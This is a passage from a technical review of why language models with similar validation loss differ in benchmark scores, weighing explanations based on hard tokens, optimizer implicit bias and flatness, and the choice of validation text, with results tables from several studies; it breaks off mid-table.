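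The view is therefore strongest for tokens that are both decisive and still learnable. Selecting tokens by high loss alone would include many that are pure noise and leave out the numbers in a calculation.

### Scores late in the ZGCM-1 training run

One training run looks at first like a case of concentrated gains. *ZGCM-1*, published in September 2026 by Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes an open model with 7.4 billion parameters. It reports scores for 54 checkpoints from the model's general training, which covered 4.19 trillion tokens. The team tested every checkpoint with the same settings and without fine-tuning. The table gives averages over five checkpoints at each stage, in per cent.

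| Benchmark | Around 1.0 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion | Final, 3.7 to 4.2 trillion | Gain after 2.5 trillion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.32 | 56.94 | 59.52 | 2.58 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 42.75 | 52.69 | 57.15 | 4.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.07 | 69.74 | 75.90 | 6.16 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.29 | 36.46 | 43.54 | 7.08 |
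| GSM8K (word problems) | 38.64 | 57.12 | 59.09 | 1.97 |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered word problems) | 25.60 | 49.20 | 64.00 | 14.80 |

The MMLU score had made 92 per cent of its total gain by 2.5 trillion tokens, while scores in programming and some of the mathematics kept improving. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had already learned common knowledge and was now learning harder skills.

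The individual benchmark results fit this view less well. GSM-Symbolic has the largest late gain, but the team used only 50 of its questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a single score a standard error of about seven points. Its questions are GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, and GSM8K gained only 1.97 points over the same period. If the model had been getting better at mathematical reasoning in general, GSM8K should have risen more. HellaSwag, which had 1,004 questions and only requires picking a sensible continuation, gained more than twice as much as GSM8K.

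This comparison also lacks the loss over the same interval. The training-loss chart in *ZGCM-1* covers mid-training, a later phase with different data. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data gives a rough estimate of 0.01 nats for the fall in loss between 2.5 and 3.9 trillion tokens. A fall of that size would be hard to see on a chart, and the gains of 2 to 15 points would look large beside it. But the formula describes other models trained on other text, so it cannot establish what happened in this run. The team monitored perplexity and bits per byte during training and has released its logs, which would allow a direct check.

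Even a nearly flat loss would not show why scores rose. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, was constant, so a late reduction in it cannot explain the higher scores. But the last two stages in the table came after the team had increased the share of code and mathematics and added reasoning material. Scores in those subjects could rise because the model saw more relevant text, whether or not the gains in prediction fell on hard tokens.

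A difference in loss can look smaller than it is when it is reported as perplexity. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) measured the perplexity of four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the same worked solutions to algebra questions, which the largest model had written. The perplexities ranged from 1.4 to 2.0, and the paper calls them similar. In nats, however, the average loss ranged from 0.34 to 0.69, so the highest was about twice the lowest. Perplexity cannot go below 1, and near that limit a small difference in perplexity can be a large relative difference in loss.

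Hang and colleagues' models with 1.5 billion parameters are a similar case. With two adjustments to the architecture, smaller starting values raised the mean score on eight benchmarks from 22.5 to 25.0 per cent, and the GSM8K score from 2.7 to 7.6. Hang and colleagues report separate effects on loss that add up to a gap of about 0.08 nats. On the RedPajama curve, a gap of that size at a loss of 2.5 corresponds to about two points of average error. The benchmarks differ, but the improvement in the mean is close to what we would expect from average loss alone.

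### Predictions that set this view apart

The view makes several predictions that its rivals do not share:

- **Where the late gains fall.** Late in training, a small share of tokens should account for most of the remaining fall in loss, and they should be largely the same tokens from one checkpoint to the next. The second condition matters because, as Wang and colleagues found on an artificial task, a token contributes to the fall in average loss only around the time the model learns it. Gains could therefore be concentrated at every moment and still spread over most of the text in the end.
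- **Models with equal average loss.** If one of them scores higher, it should have lower loss on the learnable, decisive tokens and slightly higher loss on the rest. If average loss were enough, dividing up the text would add nothing. If the cause were the training procedure, the scores could differ even when the losses matched on every slice.
- **The same validation text.** The difference should be visible within ordinary validation text once someone selects the right tokens. If developers are measuring loss on the wrong text, no selection from it will be enough, and they will need text closer to the tasks.
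- **Changes in training.** Giving more weight to the minority should raise scores even if average loss stays the same or gets slightly worse. Improving only the bulk should lower average loss with little effect on scores.

A fair test requires researchers to choose the slice of text before they see the task scores. With thousands of possible slices and only a few models, the loss on some slice will match almost any pattern of scores by chance.

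## The view that the training procedure matters beyond the loss

The third explanation starts from the fact that very different settings of a model's millions or billions of parameters can give the same average loss. Training ends at just one of these settings, and which one depends on the optimizer (the rule that turns errors on a batch of text into changes to the parameters), the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of steps and the shape of the model. Researchers call a training method's tendency to end at some settings rather than others with the same loss its implicit bias. On this view, some of those settings are more useful for tasks, so two models with equal loss can score differently because their developers trained them differently.

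The idea of implicit bias comes from work on classifiers trained on a limited set of labelled examples, where it helps explain why a model that fits its examples perfectly also works on new ones. Liu and colleagues point out that it plays a different role in language models, which train on so much text that their loss on new text is close to their loss on the training text. In language models, implicit bias has to explain a difference between models that predict new text equally well.

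### Equal loss on artificial text

On natural text, two models with the same loss may both be well above the lowest possible loss and have different things left to learn. Liu and colleagues used artificial text to rule this out. Their main data set came from a random grammar with 200 tokens and 50 grammatical symbols, which produced sentences of up to 32 tokens. Each task was to name the symbol that had generated a stretch of the sentence, which was 32 tokens long in task A, 16 in task B and 8 in task C. Guessing at random among the 50 symbols would be right 2 per cent of the time.

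The table compares three ways of reaching almost the same loss on this text, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196 nats. The accuracies come from linear probes.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The first two models had the same architecture and 235 million parameters. In adversarial training, the researchers repeatedly fitted a probe to some of the task's examples, then changed the model's features to make the probe fail on other examples, while still training the model to predict tokens well. The resulting model did worse on task B than a normally trained model with only 9 million parameters. The look-up table involved no training. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities for every token from the grammar and gave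 them to the probe as features.

No developer would train a model adversarially in this way, so the second row shows only that a model can predict very well and have poor features. The look-up table is more informative because it has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. The normally trained model's higher accuracy on these tasks therefore did not come from better prediction.

Normal training also produced differences at equal loss. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had converged, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Increasing model size raised probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar data, by 4.5 on text from a hidden Markov model (a simpler random process with unobserved states), and by 2.0 on text written by a small language model, OPT.

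### Flatness

Liu and colleagues looked for a property that would separate the better models from the worse ones, and proposed flatness. A model is at a flat minimum if small changes to its parameters hardly raise its loss, and at a sharp one if they raise it a lot. The measure is the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters, and its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If every parameter receives a small independent random change with variance s², then at a minimum

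expected rise in loss ≈ ½ s² Tr(H)

so a model with half the trace loses half as much from the same disturbance.

A lower trace went with higher accuracy in all three kinds of comparison. On task C, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7 per cent, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2 per cent. Across model sizes on the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. When training continued after the loss had converged, the trace kept falling and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data.

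There is a theoretical reason to expect training to drift towards flat minima. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, estimates from a small batch of text which direction will lower the loss. Even a perfect model cannot foresee which of several plausible tokens will come next, so these estimates stay noisy at the minimum and the parameters keep moving. For a perfect model, the covariance of the noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Liu and colleagues proved that the parameters then move, on average, along

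dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr(H)

where θ stands for the parameters and the movement stays within the settings that have minimal loss. The proof assumes that these settings form a smooth connected surface, that training starts on it, and that the learning rate is extremely small. It also covers only SGD, while the models in the table used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models.

The same reasoning could explain the effect of model size. A larger model can reproduce any smaller one, for example by duplicating its parameters, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as the smaller model's.

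It is less clear why flatness should make features useful. Liu and colleagues proved a connection for one toy language of matching brackets. A small model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the opening and closing ones, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Counting is the flatter solution, and it also works on strings that break the language's rules. For the other data sets, the evidence is a correlation. Adversarial training changed both the features and the flatness, so the experiment cannot show that one caused the other.

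### Nearly equal loss on natural text

Researchers can't bring a model to the floor on natural text, but they can match two models' losses closely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their training text came from many sources, such as mathematics, code and general writing. Each source has its own best parameter settings, and a model that minimises the average loss may be close to all of them or far from most of them. Chen and colleagues argue that being close is better for new tasks. In a simplified case where the loss on every source is a bowl of the same shape, they proved that

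expected loss on a new task = C + (a/K) σ²

where C is the training loss, K is the number of sources, a is the steepness of the bowls and σ² measures how scattered their lowest points are. Two models can have the same C and different σ². The formula assumes that the new task resembles the sources as much as they resemble one another, and its second term shrinks as the number of sources grows.

The Nexus method is meant to reduce the scatter. A copy of the model takes a small step on each of several batches of text in turn, and the optimizer treats the copy's total movement as the direction for updating the real model. This favours updates that help several sources at once, with almost no overhead. The method adds one setting, the size of the small steps, and the researchers chose the largest value they tested that did not raise validation loss.

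The table shows their results for 3-billion-parameter models under two learning-rate schedules. The learning rate stays constant for most of training and then falls in the main schedule, but falls gradually in the cosine schedule. Benchmark scores are in per cent.

| Measure | Main: AdamW | Main: Nexus | Cosine: AdamW | Cosine: Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.606 | 1.602 | 1.526 | 1.528 |
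| Loss on separate text (nats) | 1.302 | 1.290 | 1.255 | 1.250 |
| Mean loss on benchmark text (nats) | 1.633 | 1.601 | 1.572 | 1.541 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 44.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 32.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 41.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 47.8 | 48.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
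| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 36.6 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 34.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 29.6 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (its hardest part) | 22.6 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 27.3 |
| Mean of the eight benchmarks | 37.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 43.4 |

Under the main schedule, Nexus lowered validation loss by only 0.004 nats but raised the mean score by 3.2 points. On the RedPajama curve, at a loss of 2.5, a fall of that size corresponds to a gain of about 0.1 points. The advantage lasted when the researchers doubled the training text, with mean scores of 41.7 per cent with Nexus and 38.0 per cent without it. It also grew with model size, starting at 0.8 points for the model with 130 million parameters.

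The 15-point gain on GSM8K is the most striking result but also the least dependable. It accounts for more than half of the rise in the mean, and it did not appear under the cosine schedule. The mathematics and programming scores are all whole percentages, so each test probably had about 100 questions. A single score near 50 per cent would then have a standard error of about five points. The losses on the benchmark texts are more consistent: Nexus lowered them on all eight benchmarks under both schedules, by about 0.03 nats on average. Under the cosine schedule, the loss on GSM8K text fell by 0.043 nats, more than under the main schedule, even though accuracy dropped by a point.

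The evidence that Nexus works by bringing the sources' best settings closer together is weak. To measure the distance, the researchers trained each finished model on a task until they found the nearest good setting. Nexus reduced the distance from 3.418 to 3.326 for GSM8K, but only from 2.812 to 2.806 for the separate text. With Nexus, the updates that would help on GSM8K were also slightly less aligned with those for the training text than with AdamW, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

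Chen and colleagues also tested Muon, a newer optimizer that several developers have adopted. It lowered validation loss by 0.029 nats and raised the mean score by 2.3 points. When they plotted loss on the benchmarks against validation loss, the curves for AdamW and Muon almost coincided, while Nexus departed from that curve because its designers built it to do so. Choosing between AdamW and Muon therefore seems to affect benchmark loss only through average loss, which is consistent with the first explanation.

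### Deep and wide models

The shape of a model may also matter. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) introduced Keel, a design that keeps training stable in models with hundreds of layers. The paper also compared two models of the standard design, each with 3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. One had 512 narrow layers and the other 128 layers that were twice as wide. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss, but the mean scores on 14 benchmarks were practically the same, at 52.2 per cent for the wide model and 52.3 per cent for the deep one.

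The deep model scored higher on GSM8K (38.1 to 35.3 per cent) and MMLU (52.9 to 51.5 per cent). The wide model scored higher on eight of the other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage. These two tasks are close to ordinary text prediction, so it makes sense that the wide model, which had the lower loss, did better on them.

However, the deep model's peak learning rate was twice the wide model's. When Chen and Wei also trained the deep model at the lower rate, its mean score was 49.4 per cent and its GSM8K score was 31.1, both below the wide model's. The comparison shows that a model with higher loss can match one with lower loss, but it does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of the learning rate.

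In another of Chen and Wei's comparisons, both designs used the same learning rates. At the smallest rate tested, Keel had slightly higher training loss than the standard design with the same number of layers, but a higher mean score (50.5 per cent against 49.5). Chen and Wei leave the cause open. The models in both comparisons differ in design, so the first explanation's claim that average loss is enough does not cover them. Other choices of this kind include the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model and the size of the initial parameters.

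### Effects that appear after fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a model straight after its main training. They usually fine-tune it first, and a model that predicts text well may still be hard to adapt. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* uses the word plasticity for how well a model learns new tasks in further training. The clearest reversal it found was among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens:

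| Weight decay | Validation loss (nats) | Mean accuracy before fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 2.6088 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56 |

Before fine-tuning, models with lower loss were more accurate on five common benchmarks. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with stronger weight decay outperformed the one with the usual setting, and the model with a decay of 0.3 did best. A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss, or the highest score before fine-tuning, would have missed the one that did best afterward.

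This group contains few models, and the one with the usual setting came from another research project. There is more evidence for the wider pattern. The researchers fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter models that had been trained on less text, varying the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Across the resulting 216 models, stronger weight decay in the original training still helped.

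The researchers also looked for a mechanism. Linear probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles more accurately in models trained with stronger weight decay, so the features needed for these tasks were easier to read out. These models also had simpler attention matrices and a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The researchers call these findings correlational because they could not change one of these properties while holding the others fixed.

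Too much training can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on benchmarks until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the final checkpoint scored up to 3 points lower than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 points lower on several standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

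The checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the trained parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first, the benefit of extra training outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond a certain point, perplexity after adding noise began to rise. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier when that rate was higher. Lowering the rate limits the damage but also restricts what the model can learn.

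The effect is not universal. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, its scores on the image tasks did not fall, although it lost more of what it had learned earlier.

Sensitivity to noise is closely related to the trace of the Hessian, a measure of the loss's curvature, so flatter models should be less fragile. Yet Liu and colleagues found that models became flatter with more training, while Springer and colleagues found that they became more fragile. Liu and colleagues measured models whose loss could barely fall further, whereas Springer and colleagues measured models whose loss was still falling. More training therefore does not reliably produce a flatter model, and developers may have to aim for flatness directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested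 one way to do this, sharpness-aware training, in models with 60 million parameters. The method lowers the loss at nearby parameter settings as well as at the current one. Both this method and a high peak learning rate reduced the curvature of the loss in the direction that fine-tuning moves the parameters.

### Which results the hard-text view could explain

If a benchmark uses only predictions, models with identical predictions get the same score, regardless of their training procedure or how flat their minima are. So when two models with equal validation loss reliably get different scores on such a benchmark, their predictions must differ, at least on the benchmark's text.

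The difference may also be present in the validation set, with lower loss on some slices cancelling higher loss on others. On the hard-text view, the slices where the better-scoring model has lower loss consist of hard, learnable tokens. But if the validation set contains nothing like the benchmark, the losses could match on every slice. Two models can also give the same probability to the token that came next and divide the rest differently among the other tokens, and no loss measured on that text would show this.

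Models can score almost the same on one test set but very differently on cases it lacks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On held-out examples of the same kind, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue from theory that models with practically the same predictions on the training distribution, and hence the same test loss, can differ in how they extend rules to new cases, learn from examples in a prompt and respond to fine-tuning. Average loss puts little or no weight on text that is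 very rare or absent in the training distribution, so it barely constrains what a model predicts on such text.

Nexus is the best candidate for an explanation based on slices of text. Its benchmark scores depend only on the model's predictions, and the lower loss on the benchmark texts confirms that those predictions changed. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the training text from 10 to 70 per cent, the benefit of Nexus for mathematics shrank, while its benefit for general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Nexus therefore seems to help most with subjects that are scarce in the training text. A scarce subject has little weight in the average loss, so a small rise in loss elsewhere could hide a gain on it. That would support the hard-text view's claim about small slices, but scarce text isn't necessarily hard to predict. The training procedure would still be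 the cause of the gains, even if they lay in particular slices. Measuring validation loss separately for each source would test this explanation.

Differences in loss on particular slices of text could also explain the results for the deep and wide models. Their average losses were clearly different, so their predictions were too. The deep model may have had lower loss than the wide model on the tokens that matter for word problems, but higher loss on ordinary text.

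The argument does not apply to the fine-tuning results, because they also depend on the parameters. Differences in loss on particular slices of text could still explain the weight decay results, since those models made different predictions, and lower loss on some slice might go along with better fine-tuning. This explanation is harder to defend for overtraining. Adding random noise to the parameters teaches a model nothing, yet it did more damage the longer the model had trained, which suggests that the parameters themselves are the cause.

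Only the look-up table completely rules out the hard-text view. Because its probabilities are exactly right, no model can have lower expected loss on any slice of text, hard or easy, that is chosen without looking at the hidden tokens, yet the table's features were still the least useful.

*All or None* (2024) discusses a theorem that limits how far this result applies to next-token models whose final features feed into a linear layer that produces the predictions. If two such models have identical predictions and the same number of features, and their features are varied enough, then each model's final features are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A linear probe could then, in principle, do equally well on both. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because their models filled in blanks and the look-up table supplied probabilities, which are not a linear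 function of the features that produce them. But if two next-token models meet the theorem's conditions, any difference in usefulness would have to come from their earlier layers or from how their parameters respond to further training.

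## The view that the loss is measured on the wrong text

The fourth explanation is that lower loss does lead to higher scores, provided that developers measure it on text that resembles the tasks. They usually don't, because validation sets tend to come from the same sources as the training text. Those sources are mostly web pages, few of which look like a math exam or a programming problem. The remedy is to choose validation text on the right subjects, regardless of how hard it is to predict.

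When a subject such as mathematics makes up a small share of the validation set, a slightly higher loss on the rest of the text can offset a gain on that subject in the average. A gain on a few hard tokens can be offset in the same way. The two views therefore differ only in how to pick out the text that matters.

### What a model learns from web text

A model tends to learn the most common patterns in its training text first. In a general web crawl, forum styles, celebrity gossip and news are far more common than advanced mathematics. On this view, a model trained on such a crawl must be very large, or train for very long, before it learns much mathematics. This hardly matters while the model is weak, because almost any progress in predicting web pages also helps with simple sums and code. As the model improves, more of the remaining loss comes from things that no benchmark tests. Lower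 web loss probably still goes with higher scores, but the link gets much weaker.

Careful selection of training text would then work by making the desired patterns common, so that a smaller model learns them sooner. How hard the text is to predict matters little, and good models often predict advanced mathematics and code better than ordinary prose. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured the loss of two open models from the Qwen series. The smaller model had a loss of 1.89 nats per token on Wikipedia articles and 0.95 on Python code, and the larger one had losses of 1.43 and 0.81. The losses on algebra solutions in *Landscape of Thoughts* were lower still, but a language model wrote those solutions, which makes them easier to predict. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found poems much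 harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia.

People find mathematics hard because they have to work out the next step, while loss depends on how many continuations remain plausible. A textbook proof follows conventions, and each line limits what can come next. A blogger can change the subject, choose an odd word or name a friend whom no other page mentions. A developer who picked out the highest-loss tokens in a web crawl would get many from blogs and poems.

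This counts against equating "hard for people" with "high loss", but it doesn't rule out the hard-text view. A proof can have a low average loss and still contain a few steps with high loss. Predicting the next token of a correct solution is also easier than producing the solution, because the model is given all the correct steps up to that point.

### Loss on different kinds of text

Magnusson and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's loss can depend heavily on the text used to measure it. They trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens, changing only the source of the training text. The model trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, which correspond to losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 entries in its vocabulary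 would have given a loss of only 10.8 nats. The second collection contained a lot of LaTeX, the code that scientists use to typeset formulas, and the filters behind C4 had probably removed most such text.

Both collections would count as academic writing, so a subject label is not enough to determine what the loss measures. Text length also affects the loss. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexity, while long threads from the message board 4chan had low perplexity because they gave the models more context.

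Even on mathematical text, the average loss depends heavily on how well a model predicts ordinary English, because many of the common tokens that dominate the total loss appear in text on any subject.

In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues found that lower loss on a given source of text went with higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others. They advise against simply optimising for the sources whose loss correlates with scores on a particular task, since the correlation may change with the training text.

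### Changing the validation text

The most direct recent test is in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an open model from the Russian technology company Yandex. The team used small training runs to predict the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) for a large run, and at first judged the small runs by their loss on held-out training documents. To check the prediction, the team trained two models on 2 trillion tokens, one with the recommended batch size and one with half of it. If the prediction had been right, the smaller batch would not have helped, but it raised the mean benchmark score by 0.46 points. Ten of 59 benchmarks improved significantly and one got worse, whereas chance alone would produce about three significant changes.

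The team then ranked models by their loss on several kinds of text and compared each ranking with the one by mean benchmark score:

| Validation text | Agreement with the benchmark ranking (%) |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42 |
| Selected web documents | 87 |
| Selected benchmark text | 93 |
| Selected code | 94 |

If agreement means the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, guessing would reach 50 per cent. On that reading, the loss on training documents was useless for choosing between these models. Switching to the new validation sets raised the predicted best learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082, with an uncertainty of 0.00021.

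The other three figures are probably too favourable. Yandex chose the code sets because their loss agreed with programming benchmarks, so the high agreement is partly a product of that selection. Testing the same sets on a new group of models would show how much of the agreement remains. The result still shows that held-out text can be a poor guide even when it closely matches the training text. Nexus also supports this, since under its main schedule it lowered loss more on separate text than on its validation set.

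In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote new validation text instead of selecting existing text. They grouped 16 benchmarks into six areas, such as knowledge, code generation and reasoning. For each area, a language model extracted the concepts and methods its questions required. A search tool then found related web passages, a second model discarded the irrelevant ones, and the first model expanded the rest into 86,102 new texts with questions, analyses and solutions.

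Sun and colleagues compared three ways of predicting scores for three models with different designs and training mixtures. Ordinary validation loss did not put the models on one curve, and neither did validation loss with token weights learned from two of the models. Loss on the new texts worked much better. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing a choice of tokens with a choice of text, and the result favours the choice of text. But three models are very few, and weighting tokens with weights learned from scores is not the same as selecting the hard tokens.

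They also tried simpler validation texts for the knowledge benchmarks, using a range of open models. The typical error in the predicted score was 2.6 points with the full method, 4.8 with the retrieved web passages alone, and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and their correct answers. Covering a test's subject broadly was more useful than copying its format. But the full method had an advantage, because the researchers derived its texts from the same benchmarks whose scores they predicted. The models' different tokenizers may also have distorted the comparison, since the loss was per token.

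In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model on 1 trillion tokens and then on another trillion with a larger share of synthetic text. The change caused a big jump in ordinary validation loss without a matching jump in scores, but the relationship between scores and loss on the new texts stayed the same.

Ordinary validation loss can still predict task performance when the training data change. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compared several ways of stretching limited training data and found that validation loss predicted the models' loss on correct answers to GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval. Validation loss also predicted their mean accuracy on five other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The accuracy result is less relevant to mathematics and programming, where the study could only use loss because small models score close to chance.

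### More experts, lower loss and worse mathematics

If average loss mostly reflects knowledge of the web, a change that helps a model store facts should lower the loss without necessarily improving mathematics. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained 16-layer mixture-of-experts models in three widths. Each layer had 8 to 256 experts, of which 2 to 16 processed each token. They trained every model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical sources.

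Adding experts makes a model much larger but barely increases the computation per token. Based on the published dimensions, going from 8 to 128 experts at the greatest width raises the experts' combined size from about 3 billion to 52 billion parameters. Each token uses two experts, which contain only 0.8 billion of these parameters.

As the number of experts grew, training and validation loss fell steadily. The loss on correct answers to TriviaQA and HellaSwag also fell, and accuracy on both rose. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, accuracy and the loss on correct answers both improved at first and then got worse. Mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter. For 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion parameters in total, or roughly 16 experts per layer in the widest models.

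The test method did not cause the decline. The decline remained when Nakamura and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem and took the most common one, and when they trained the models further with reinforcement learning. It also remained when they removed the GSM8K training problems and synthetic text derived from them.

The paper's explanation is that extra experts let the model store more facts, but each expert then trains on less text, which hurts reasoning more than recall. As the wrong-text view predicts, the loss on GSM8K answers rose with the error rate, so measuring loss on that text would have revealed the problem.

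Results from a longer training run also fit this view. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model, with 16 experts and the greatest width, once on 125 billion tokens and once on 1 trillion. Judging by the sizes of their data sources, the longer run had about 24 times as much general web text but only twice as much mathematics. Scores are in per cent.

| Benchmark | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | Gain (points) |
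|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| HellaSwag | 42.6 | 53.8 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 31.8 | 36.3 | 4.5 |
| GSM-Plus | 18.8 | 21.4 | 2.6 |

Their programming experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. They trained new models on 95 billion tokens of Python and 30 billion of web text, so about three quarters of the text was Python. Yet beyond a certain number of experts, scores on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP fell while training loss continued to improve. A defender of the view could reply that the models saw the Python text four times and may have partly memorised it, or that a collection of Python files is still unlike a request to write one function. If so, the right text must be defined much more narrowly than by its subject.

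At the same training loss, models also did better at mathematics if they used more experts per token or were trained with a lower learning rate. The lower rate helped even though higher rates led to flatter minima, which Liu and colleagues had associated with more useful features.

### Word overlap between training text and benchmarks

A different kind of evidence comes from changing the training text and seeing which scores move. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the vocabulary of a training corpus matches that of a benchmark:

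mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is the same share in the corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the benchmark. This is the average loss, in bits per word, of a predictor that knows only how often each word occurs in the corpus. Calculating it does not require a language model.

They trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on samples of three web collections, C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They also trained models of the smallest size on OpenWebText. On each of the eight benchmarks in the main comparison, the largest models were more accurate when the mismatch was lower. FineWeb-Edu, which its developers had filtered for educational pages, was best for school science. C4 has a reputation for lower quality, but it was best for HellaSwag and for PIQA's questions on everyday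 physics.

All the collections contained nearly every word in the benchmarks, so the difference lay in how often those words occurred. But the collections also differed in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues ranked the documents within each collection by their effect on the mismatch with seven target benchmarks, and kept the best 20 per cent. They trained some models on 70 billion tokens of this text and others on the same amount of randomly chosen text from the same collection. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over three runs with FineWeb-Edu.

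| Parameters | Benchmarks | Random documents | Selected documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | Seven targets | 59.12 | 61.85 |
| 1.34 billion | Four others | 42.60 | 43.40 |
| 3.33 billion | Seven targets | 62.80 | 64.64 |
| 3.33 billion | Four others | 44.85 | 45.61 |

Most of the gain was on the target benchmarks. With DCLM, accuracy on them rose each time the selection became stricter, while accuracy on the other benchmarks showed no trend. Leaked test questions explain only a small part of the gain. When the researchers removed DCLM documents that shared 13-word sequences with the benchmarks and retrained the smaller model, 3.40 points of the original 4.13-point gain remained.

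They also tried the filter late in the training of a model with 30 billion parameters. Training on 200 billion tokens of a mixture that included filtered web text raised its MMLU score from 71.17 to 74.28 per cent, compared with 75.61 after about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. Without a run on 200 billion unfiltered tokens, it is hard to tell how much the filter contributed.

These experiments show that training on text with the right vocabulary helps mainly with the corresponding tasks. They do not test whether validation loss on such text predicts scores. Kim and colleagues also found that the mismatch failed to rank corpora correctly on benchmarks of grammar and arithmetic. Word matching therefore explains arithmetic scores least well, although arithmetic is one of the skills this view is meant to explain. The benchmarks on which the mismatch did rank corpora correctly compare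 the probabilities of given answers, which is close to ordinary text prediction.

### The setting with the best perplexity

In a small but well-controlled experiment, Chen and Yao changed how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, combines its experts, without further training. In each layer, the model gives a weight to each of its 256 experts, uses the 8 with the highest weights and divides those weights by their sum. To save computation, Chen and Yao used only 6 experts. Dividing by the sum of 6 weights makes the experts' combined output too strong, so they also tried dividing by the sum of the top 8 or 16 weights. The table gives perplexity relative to the unmodified model and accuracy on 2,000 MMLU questions.

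| Experts in use | Weights in the sum | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on code | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
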